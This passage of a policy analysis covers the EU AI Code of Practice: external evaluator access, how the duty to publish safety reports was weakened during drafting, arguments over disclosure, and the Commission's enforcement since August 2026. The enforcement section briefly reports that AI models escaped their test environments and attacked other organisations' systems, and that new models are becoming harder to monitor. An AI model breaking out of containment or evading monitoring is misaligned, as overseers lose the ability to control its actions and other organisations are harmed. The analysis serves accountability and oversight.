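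The developer also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators mustn't, for example, deliberately disrupt the model or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

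This improves on the developer's own summary because the evaluators choose the words and there is a time limit. But the developer selects the evaluators, and the Code doesn't define how many are "adequate". The duty to provide access also doesn't apply to a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer. A model could therefore have neither a public summary nor testing by outside evaluators with special access, although anyone could still test the ordinary version that customers use.

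The AI Office is still working out what it expects of external evaluations. Mondaq reports that the Office's information requests of late August 2026 also included questions about them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and 19 organisations discussed this plan with the Office in July 2026.

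The AI Office has planned a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, which give outsiders employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, asks what publication rights these evaluators should have, and on what grounds a developer might redact their reports or delay them, and for how long. It also asks if reports could indicate what was redacted and whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Readers of the developers' own summaries would benefit from the same information.

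### Two models on a timeline

Suppose a developer that has signed the safety chapter plans to release a model called Alder in March 2027 and a cheaper, slightly weaker one called Birch in September. On 11 January it notifies the Commission that Alder will meet the condition for systemic risk. The table shows the main events and what each audience receives. It assumes that the AI Office accepts a late Model Report.

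| Date in 2027 | Event | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | The developer confirms its framework | Full framework by 15 February | Summary if necessary, with no deadline |
| 1 March | Alder goes on the market | Interim report | No safety summary due yet |
| 22 March | The 15 business days run out | Full Model Report | No safety summary due yet |
| 12 April | The developer publishes its summary of the Alder report | Already has the full text | Summary |
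| 31 May | An evaluator tells the developer that Alder's filters fail in long conversations | Updated report if this undermines the justification | Nothing yet |
| 12 July | The 30 business days run out | Can read the published findings | The evaluator's findings, if it publishes them |
| 6 September | Birch goes on the market | Model Report comparing Birch with Alder | No summary required |
| 8 November | The developer learns that attackers used Alder in a serious cybersecurity breach | Initial incident report by 13 November | Nothing required |

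Alder's full Model Report includes a test in which the model answered 60% of questions about a difficult virology procedure correctly, compared with 50% for human experts. With the developer's filters on, it answered only 8%. The AI Office can read how the developer ran the test and see at least five of the answers. The public summary states that Alder could help people with some biological training, and that the developer has added filters and considers the remaining risk acceptable. This summary probably meets the minimum in Measure 10.2.

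A reader of the summary can't tell whether the questions were hard enough, whether the developer seriously tried to get the model's best answers, how narrowly Alder passed, or whether the developer left out a second test with a worse result. The evaluator's July findings help with one of these problems by showing that the filters were less reliable than the summary suggested. The developer might repair the filters and still consider Alder's risks acceptable.

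When Birch comes out, the developer uses Alder as the reference model. Birch scores slightly lower on every relevant benchmark, so it doesn't need a summary. An outsider who finds no summary can't tell from that alone whether the developer is relying on the exemption, has decided that a summary isn't necessary, or hasn't got round to publishing one.

The breach in November then affects both models. Suppose the developer concludes on 6 December that Alder's risk of enabling cyberattacks is no longer acceptable. The developer has to improve Alder's safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can no longer use Alder as a safe reference for that risk. It has six months, until 6 June 2028, to find another reference model for Birch or complete the steps it skipped, which could include publishing a summary. Until then, Birch can stay on the market without a published summary.

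## How the EU publication duties changed in drafting, and the arguments over them

The EU Code went through three public drafts before the final text of July 2025, and each revision weakened the duty to publish safety reports. Other disclosure duties changed less, and the drafters softened one in March 2025 but restored it in July.

### Three drafts and a final text

Independent experts, known as the chairs and vice-chairs, led the drafting. Their first draft, published on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), called for developers to publish their Model Reports. Developers objected that this was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act, according to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

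The chairs kept the duty in December but made it easier to meet. A developer could publish a system card instead of the report. It could also remove sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do damage out of proportion to the benefit for society. The draft proposed publication deadlines of 15 working days after a developer sent a framework to the AI Office and five days after it released a model in the EU. These deadlines were among the draft's "key performance indicators", all of which the chairs dropped in March.

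The third draft, from March 2025, made publication conditional. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that publishing redacted frameworks and Model Reports was already common in the industry, but say they changed the commitment to align it better with the Act. Promising to continue a common practice shouldn't have burdened developers much, though a company may prefer to keep even an easy practice optional.

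The table gives the operative words on publication from December onwards.

| What the public gets | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and Model Reports | "commit to publishing" | "where necessary" | "if and insofar as necessary", and only a "summarised version" | Narrowed twice |
| Summary of the copyright policy | "commit to making publicly available" | "encouraged to make publicly available" | Encouraged to publish | Narrowed in March |
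| Information on web crawlers | "commit to making public" | "reasonable measures to enable" rightsholders to obtain it | Must publish | Narrowed in March, restored in July |
| Model documentation | "encouraged to consider" | "encouraged to consider" | "encouraged to consider" | Kept |

The condition of necessity appears in both of the last two versions, but the final text narrowed the safety duty in four other ways:

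- In March, a developer would publish the framework itself, with redactions. In July, it publishes a summary.
- In March, the summary of a Model Report covered the methods of the risk assessment and the reasons for releasing the model. The final minimum is a high-level description of the results and safeguards.
- In March, as in December, a developer had to weigh commercial damage against the benefit to society before it removed sensitive business information. The final measure doesn't include this test.
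- The final text exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The March measure on publication had no such exemption.

The final wording makes it much easier for a developer to justify withholding a test result as commercially sensitive, such as a finding that its model is much more useful to hackers than rival models are. The March wording would have required the developer to weigh the public's interest in knowing the result against the lost sales.

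The documentation was never meant mainly for the public, so changes to it affected authorities and customers. The December draft listed "a description of all tests and test results" among the information that authorities could request. The March form, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani), asked for evaluation results only from developers of models with systemic risk, and only if the Model Report didn't already include them. The final form has no field for evaluation results. Between December and March, the chairs also removed three items from the documentation: the names of the organisations that manage data workers, the location of the training hardware and the carbon emissions from training.

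The retention period also got shorter. The March draft required developers to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after they withdrew the model from the market. The final text counts the ten years from the day the model goes on sale, so a developer whose model stays on the market for four years can discard the file four years earlier. But customers gained a 14-day deadline for answers to their requests, where the March draft had required answers only "in a timely manner".

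Drafting moved some information from the public to the regulator, but the AI Office also lost automatic access to some. The March draft required developers to send it each assessment of whether their framework was adequate, within five business days. The final text requires this for the framework and its updates, but doesn't mention the assessment.

### The letter from members of the European Parliament

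When the final text came out, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained to the Commission. The group included Axel Voss, Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. They alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute, and that the final text contained weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. They also asked how this respected due process, when Parliament had not been consulted on the changes and "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

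The drafts support part of the first allegation. All four cuts to safety publication listed above came after the March draft, the last one open to public consultation. But comparing the texts can't show whether the drafters made these cuts in April or in the last week, or who asked for them.

The claim about early access is harder to assess, because the MEPs hedged it with "reportedly" and IAPP offers no further evidence. Developers did have organised access to the drafters through workshops that the chairs held throughout the process. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs were then also planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies. None of this shows who saw the last version before publication.

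IAPP reports no reply from the Commission or the chairs to the letter. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, welcomed the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", which doesn't address the MEPs' question. Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, also argued in a separate statement that developers had won important concessions and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code.

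### What civil society and industry wanted

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft required developers to disclose only "contact details" and left meaningful information about data, models and outcomes optional. It wanted the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". CAIDP's objection is accurate for the draft's transparency section but overstated for the draft as a whole, because the safety section still contained a conditional duty to publish frameworks and reports.

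COMMUNIA, an association that defends users' rights in copyright law, focused mainly on copyright in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It welcomed several changes in the Code's third draft but complained that the chairs had weakened both the summary of the copyright policy and the duty to publish information about crawlers. Creators who want to keep their work out of training data can enforce their opt-outs only if they know what developers do about them. The final text addressed the complaint about crawlers but not the one about the summary.

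Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had interests on both sides because it develops models and also serves many small firms that build on other people's. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) argued that more public disclosure would support safety, innovation and fair competition. It also regretted that information on energy use, evaluations and measures against personal data in training sets would now go only to national authorities, since customers need it to judge where they can safely use a model. Customers do need this information, but the December table had already reserved test results, energy use and these measures for the authorities, so the chairs did not take it away from customers in March.

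Two industry papers are available from the German parliament's lobby register, though neither names its author. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* warned that the documentation would expose trade secrets, create information hazards, invite misinterpretation and confuse customers. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the transparency section's closer fit with the Act but asked for further cuts, such as reporting the amount of training data as a range and leaving out how developers generate synthetic data.

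Neither paper mentions the duty to publish frameworks and Model Reports. Their arguments about secrecy concern a form that goes to authorities and customers, who must keep it confidential. Developers were therefore asking to disclose less to the regulator as well as to the public, so their position is harder to read as a simple preference for telling the regulator everything in private.

The industry groups were still dissatisfied in July. According to IAPP, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe called the final Code too prescriptive and thought it went beyond the Act. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council was more neutral, saying companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable.

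### The case for publication

One argument for publication is that outsiders will find errors that a small regulator misses. This works only if the published text is detailed enough to reveal an error, someone with the right skills reads it, and someone acts on what that reader finds.

The training-data summaries give some support to this argument, since it was university researchers who reported that the lists of crawled websites were missing. But the researchers had a detailed template to check the summaries against. A virologist could not check a safety summary that says only that a model's biological risks are "acceptable after mitigation". The argument therefore supports publishing methods and results much more than it supports the short summaries that the final Code accepts.

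Defenders of confidentiality can answer that the AI Office could hire the same virologist and have her sign a confidentiality agreement. This would help where officials already suspect a problem, but it wouldn't bring in people nobody thought to ask, such as a doctoral student who knows that a test's questions are all in a popular textbook. It also wouldn't help if the AI Office had the right advice and ignored it.

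A second argument is that publication lets people compare developers. The regulator can already do this because it receives every signatory's report, so publication adds something only if other people have a use for the comparison, and many do. A hospital choosing between two models might want to know which one resists manipulation better, and smaller developers could copy a rival's better test.

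The weak point is that the reports may not be comparable, as GovAI found for biological risk, and publishing them doesn't fix that. The December draft partly addressed this by having developers use the AI Office's reporting templates where available, or help create them, so that readers could compare results as easily as possible. The March version of that commitment doesn't mention templates. Templates would help officials even if no reports were published, so I think the loss of this provision deserved more attention than it got.

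The third argument is that publication lets the public check whether a developer keeps its promises and whether the regulator acts when it doesn't. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model that reaches its second-highest risk tier. If the developer publishes both the framework and its Model Reports, a journalist can see that the latest model reached that tier and that no outside expert tested it. If both go only to the AI Office, officials can see the breach, but nobody else can tell whether they did anything about it.

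However, a developer that expects journalists to hold it to its promises may make vaguer ones, such as "We will seek external input where appropriate," which is hard to break. Readers can only complain about a vague framework, but the AI Office can reject one that is too vague to satisfy the Code. So publication works best alongside a regulator that insists on specific commitments.

### The case for telling only the regulator

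Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for confidentiality. This argument depends on safety reports containing valuable secrets that rivals would learn from publication and that developers can't easily remove. Some of the material qualifies, such as the developer's plans for the next six months, which would be valuable to a competitor. But the secrets that industry listed in its papers, such as unusual features of a model's architecture and the details of each training stage, are mostly about how to build a model. A developer can report that its model helped novices with 40% of the steps in a dangerous procedure without revealing how it trained the model.

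The chairs' remark that companies already published redacted frameworks and reports also suggests that the problem is manageable. Companies might respond that they could publish safely because they chose what to publish, which is a fair reason to allow redactions but a weak reason to drop the duty to publish.

A more serious concern is that publication could help attackers. It could reveal details such as the weak points of a filter, but it could also show them which model to try first, for example by reporting that one is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control software.

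But the same sentence would also warn the people who maintain that software. The March draft explicitly listed detecting systemic risks and strengthening society's resilience against them among the purposes of publication. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly the defenders can act. A company can patch its software within weeks of a warning, but a hospital can't do much with the news that a model has become better at explaining how to grow a pathogen. This difference favours deciding case by case, and perhaps delaying publication until a known flaw has a fix. It doesn't justify withholding every test result, since a score usually reveals much less than the questions and answers behind it.

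The worry about misreading can be reasonable, even if it sounds condescending. Suppose one developer tests its model for three months with skilled biologists and reports that the model can give substantial help to a novice. Another spends an afternoon on a multiple-choice test and reports no significant risk. A newspaper may well conclude that the first model is the dangerous one. If developers expect this, they have a reason to test less thoroughly, which makes everyone less safe.

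The best remedy is to publish the method along with the result, so that a careful reader can see why the two findings differ. The drafters made this kind of mistake more likely when they dropped the methods from the required summary. Keeping the results secret wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because officials can also misread results from incompatible tests, and companies would still advertise their models as safe, with less public evidence to check the claim against.

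Finally, a company may be more candid in private. Its engineers might write "we don't understand why the model did this" in a confidential report but delete it from a public one for fear of lawsuits and headlines. This seems plausible, but it also requires companies to be candid with the AI Office, which can fine them, and their lawyers may worry more about the Office than about public readers. The chairs seem to have recognised this problem for serious incidents. They considered a recital for the March draft under which reporting such an incident would not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

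A company can also publish some information and still be candid in private, if it keeps its frank statements in the full report and writes a separate public version. It might still avoid writing down anything that would embarrass it if leaked, but that risk exists even when it publishes nothing.

### Whether a code can ask for more than the Act does

Developers also had a legal argument, which doesn't depend on whether publication is a good idea:

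1. The purpose of a code is to help developers show that they meet their obligations under the Act.
2. For general-purpose AI models, the Act explicitly requires developers to publish only a summary of the training content.
3. A code therefore can't require them to publish anything else.

The first two premises are more or less right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and leaves much of the detail to codes. Publishing a risk report could be one way to mitigate a risk, just as installing a filter is, even though Article 55 doesn't mention filters by name. The March draft cites Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate, as a legal basis for publication. This is probably where the condition of necessity came from, because publication as a means of dealing with risk is easiest to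 justify where the risk makes it necessary.

COMMUNIA argued more broadly that codes may include additional public disclosure if it contributes to the proper application of the Act, because Article 56 lets codes serve that purpose. It believed the chairs had shared this understanding when they put several copyright disclosure commitments into the first two drafts. The Code is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a commitment can decline to sign.

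The Code is voluntary, however, and COMMUNIA conceded that the Code's commitments can go only as far as developers are willing to sign. A strict publication duty might therefore have produced a better text with fewer signatories. Developers are under some pressure to sign, because non-signatories can expect more questions from the AI Office. They could reasonably complain if a code used that pressure to create obligations that the legislators had chosen to leave out.

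The chairs didn't accept this objection consistently. The industry paper on the third draft also argued that compulsory testing by outside evaluators went beyond the Act, and quoted a recital that allows developers to choose internal or external testing, but the final Code kept outside testing, with exceptions. So the legal argument alone can't explain why publication became conditional. The chairs must also have judged that outside testing was more important than publication, or that developers would resist publication more strongly.

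### Two versions of the same report

One compromise is to give the regulator the full report and the public a redacted one. The December draft took this approach, and the final Code does too when a summary is necessary. It deals reasonably well with trade secrets and dangerous details, and lets companies be more candid with officials than with the public, so most arguments for reporting only to the regulator justify redacting the public version rather than withholding it.

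But under the Code the developer initially decides what to remove, and its interests are the reason for having a public version. Marking each removal with a reason, such as "security" or "commercial", would take the developer little effort and help readers tell whether it hides dangerous information or an embarrassing test score. It would be harder to assure readers that the reasons are genuine. The AI Office has both texts and could state publicly whether the short one is a fair account of the long one, but the Code doesn't ask it to, and a busy office may not want to vouch for a company's text.

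Having a public version and a fuller one for the AI Office does little to help if the Office misses a flaw in the part that only officials see. The arrangement therefore protects the public best when the published version includes the methods and main results.

Vetted researchers could fill some of this gap. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* proposed that developers work with independent researchers to assess a model's likely effects before release, and that the findings be made public. It cited Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which created a process for vetting researchers who request data. A similar process for Model Reports could let a few approved biologists or security experts read the full text and publish their opinion of the summary. They might be wrong, but the public would have something to read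 besides the developer's own account. Somebody would have to choose these experts, pay them and settle disputes about what they may reveal.

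## Enforcing the EU Code since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, but only for breaching the AI Act. A signatory that breaks a promise in the EU Code therefore risks a fine only if the same conduct breaches the Act. Such a breach is easy to show for some broken promises but hard to show when a signatory fails to publish a safety summary, because Article 55 does not require developers to publish anything.

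### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over these developers:

- Article 91: it can request the documentation that developers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.
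- Article 93: it can tell a developer to comply with Article 53, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101: it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in principle be fined half its annual turnover. Mondaq notes that the breach must be intentional or negligent, and that the size of the fine depends on the breach's nature, gravity and duration. Under Article 101 the Commission must also consider any commitments the company has made in a code of practice, which presumably helps signatories that have mostly kept them.

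Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

Enforcement normally starts with questions to the developer. If it goes further, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 applies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how developers must give officials technical access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

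Until 2 August 2027, the Commission can't treat a missing training summary as a breach if the model was released before August 2025, though it could fine the same company over a newer model's missing summary. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out, the obligations depend on the model's type and release date as well as on the company.

Outsiders have few formal ways to start a case. Help Net Security reports that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover developers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55, so a virologist who thinks a safety summary is missing can write to the Office but can't use the tool. Business customers have their own complaints channel, and employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

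The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, can also ask it to send an information request. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that at least a third of the members must support this, and that the AI Office may refuse.

The Office also has limited staff for this work. Only 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

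### Three breaches by an invented signatory

The invented developer that released Alder in March 2027 has signed all three chapters of the Code. Its turnover is €2 billion, so the Commission could fine it up to €60 million.

Suppose the AI Office asks for the logs of Alder's virology test by 1 July and the developer doesn't reply. The Commission would have a strong case for a fine, because Article 101 allows one for ignoring a request under Article 91. It would only have to show that it sent a valid request, stating the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, and got no answer. It wouldn't have to show that Alder is dangerous or that the developer tested it badly. The developer might argue that the logs weren't necessary for checking compliance, but it would have been wiser to say so before the deadline.

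The AI Office headed its first real requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The developer might also argue from this heading that it doesn't have to answer, but the argument would probably fail. Companies don't have to answer simple requests about some AI systems, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes no such freedom for developers of models and treats requests to them as legally binding.

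Now suppose the developer answers every request but lies in its Model Report. It tells the AI Office that Alder, with its filters on, answered only 8% of the virology questions correctly, although its engineers measured 35%. This is arguably worse than silence, but Article 101 deals with it less directly. The explicit penalty for misleading information covers replies to requests, and a signatory sends its Model Report without one. The Commission could get around this in two ways:

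1. It could request the result, and the records behind it, under Article 91. If the developer repeated the figure of 8%, it would be giving false information in a reply. If it told the truth, it would be admitting that the report was wrong.
2. It could argue that the conduct behind the lie breached the Act. Article 53(1)(a) requires up-to-date documentation of evaluation results, and Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that knew its filters were failing and released Alder anyway has probably not done that.

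Either case would be strong once the Commission knew about the lie, but it might never find out. The developer also supplies the sample answers in the report, and a company willing to falsify a score could choose harmless samples. Officials would probably need a tip from an employee, or a reason to run the test themselves under Article 92.

Finally, if the reports are honest but the developer publishes no summary of them, the Commission would have a weak case. It would have to argue that publication was part of mitigating Alder's risks under Article 55(1)(b). The developer could dispute that a summary was necessary. It could also argue that leaving out one of the Code's measures isn't a breach in itself, because the Act lets companies show compliance by means other than the Code.

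It would be stronger if other people needed the information to protect themselves, for example if Alder could exploit a flaw in software that many hospitals use. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission might order the developer to publish a warning, and could fine it for refusing. But the warning would cover only one risk, so the public still wouldn't get the general summary that the Code describes.

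More likely, the AI Office would conclude that the developer wasn't adhering to the Code and would ask it more questions. A missing summary of training data would be much simpler to handle, because the Commission could rely directly on Article 53(1)(d).

### Who signed, and how they say they comply

The European Commission publishes the list of signatories and updates it as it confirms signatures.

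| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI; also Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER and AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |

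A company missing from the list hasn't necessarily refused to sign, but Meta did refuse. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company wouldn't sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Many of the smaller companies among the 22 signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. The safety chapter does not apply to them, so the AI Office probably receives fewer than 22 sets of safety reports.

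The Commission says adhering to the Code will reduce signatories' administrative burden and give them more legal certainty and trust than other ways of proving compliance. But signing doesn't protect a company from investigation. The only two companies the Commission has named as recipients of its safety questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed.

Signatories have begun to describe how they comply. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code. Such a statement can help readers see which policies are meant to fulfil which commitments, but it doesn't replace the Measure 10.2 summary of a particular model's risks.

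It is unclear whether any signatory has published a document that it presents as its Measure 10.2 summary. The measure doesn't require companies to label the summary, so a company could treat its ordinary system card as one. Many system cards contain far more than the Code's minimum. The Commission's page on the Code doesn't list such summaries.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

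Some of the requests concerned copyright and missing training summaries. Others, for developers of the most advanced models, concerned security, and Henna Virkkunen confirmed these in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises the interview, lists the main subjects:

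- how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor a model's use after release

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

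Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that on 1 September the Commission would not name the companies that had received the questions, or their countries. Euractiv had asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, but none had responded by the time it published. More than a month later, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview reported in dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She also mentioned several Chinese companies but didn't name them.

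It is still unclear how many developers received the security questions. In August Virkkunen said the requests hadn't gone to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. In November she said the Commission had asked all the main AI companies and all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon, including one from ECO, that the Commission was asking because it still lacked an overall picture,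 although the companies had reported incidents, and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The two companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody had yet been fined.

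### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

Formal proceedings would have to address the Act's exemption for models still in research and development. Lawyers told Constantin's outlet or its sources that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

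The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is easier to make if the model was already on sale when the developer tested it. If the model was a prototype that never reached the market, the developer could reply that Article 55 doesn't apply.

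The Code can't fill this gap, because a signatory's promise to assess a model that the Act doesn't cover gives the Commission grounds to ask questions but not to impose a fine. In April 2026, Anthropic was discussing cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU with the Commission. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the company had committed to the Code, which he said involved an obligation to assess and mitigate risks.

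Some campaigners want the Commission to go further whatever the answer. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding obligations rest on the developers' own declarations. The November questions give this some support. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and more requests wouldn't uncover an incident that the developer hasn't noticed.

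### What outsiders can obtain from the AI Office

The public has learned the subjects of the Commission's questions, mostly from interviews and spokespeople, but almost nothing about the answers. Under Regulation 1049/2001, on public access to documents, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those that companies have sent it. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply.

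A researcher could therefore ask for Alder's Model Report. The Commission would probably refuse to release most of it, because the regulation has exceptions for public security, commercial interests and the purpose of investigations. An overriding public interest can justify disclosure under the last two, but the researcher would need a more specific reason than a general wish for transparency. The Commission must still release any part of the report that the exceptions don't cover.

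The developer's replies to information requests would be even harder to get. In competition cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that releasing the file would cause harm. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption here and cite the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

A Model Report that isn't part of an investigation is more like the reports drug companies submit to the European Medicines Agency. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Agency's decision to release a clinical study report with limited redactions, because the company hadn't shown specifically how the release would harm it. An AI developer might likewise have to explain what harm releasing each passage would do. But the Agency wanted to release the report, whereas the AI Office might well side with the developer.

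The regulation covers only documents the Commission holds, and the Code requires developers to give the AI Office "access" to their frameworks and Model Reports. If officials read a report on the company's own system and keep no copy, the Commission may have nothing to release. A researcher might do better to ask for a document that shows how many Model Reports the Office has received and when, if one exists.

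Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. The list would show readers which models should have a Model Report, so they could look for the public summaries without having to estimate whether each model's training passed the Act's threshold.

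## Pledges to publish made to the White House and the G7

In 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Their promises didn't include the EU Code's condition that publication be necessary. But no law backed the promises, and no official was responsible for checking that developers kept them.

### What the companies promised in 2023

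Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments, two of which concern disclosure, and intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

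In the sixth commitment, companies promised to report publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on societal risks such as bias. The reports should also include the results of adversarial testing and the company's safety evaluations, though a company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, companies would publish a report for every significant new model they released.

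However, the July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best one. A slightly weaker model, such as the hypothetical Birch, would therefore not have needed a report.

In the second commitment, signatories promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to join a forum that would develop shared standards and could pass on information about new risks.

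Anyone could check whether a company had published a report and whether it covered the promised subjects. Outsiders could not check whether the report was accurate, because they had no right to see the tests behind it. The second commitment was much harder to check. Officials and rival companies would know what they had received but not what the developer had held back, and the public would know neither. A developer that had shared nothing could also say it was still working toward sharing.

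The White House commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could perhaps have treated a clearly broken promise to consumers as deception. It would have had a stronger basis for doing so under the sixth commitment than under the second.

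### The study of whether companies kept their word

Four researchers with no official role carried out the fullest check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House document, and scored all 16 signatories on them.

A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers collected documents available by 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model. They didn't use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This let companies control their scores, which the researchers considered fairer.

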